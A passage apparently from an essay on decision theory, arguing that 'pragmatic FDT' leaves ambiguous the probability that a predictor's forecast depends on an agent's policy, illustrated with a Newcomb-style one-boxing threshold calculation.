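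Pragmatic FDT only partly answers the June essay's objection about similar algorithms. It replaces the missing fact with a probability, and Demski had already suggested treating such dependencies as subjective, as Bayesians treat probabilities. But m, the probability that the forecast would have been different if the agent's policy had been different, still depends on how the policy would have changed.

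A randomized trial doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose an experimenter tests the simplified model above by altering the agent. She measures m as 1 if she changes whether the agent wants the million, because the model's answer always changes with the agent's, and as 0 if she changes whether the agent is in a hurry, because the model's answer never does. If she mixes the two kinds of change, m is the share that affect whether the agent wants the million. With $1,000,000 in the box, one-boxing is better if that share is more than one in a thousand, so almost any mixture favors one-boxing. With $2,000 in the box, the share must be more than half, and the two programs don't determine the right mixture.
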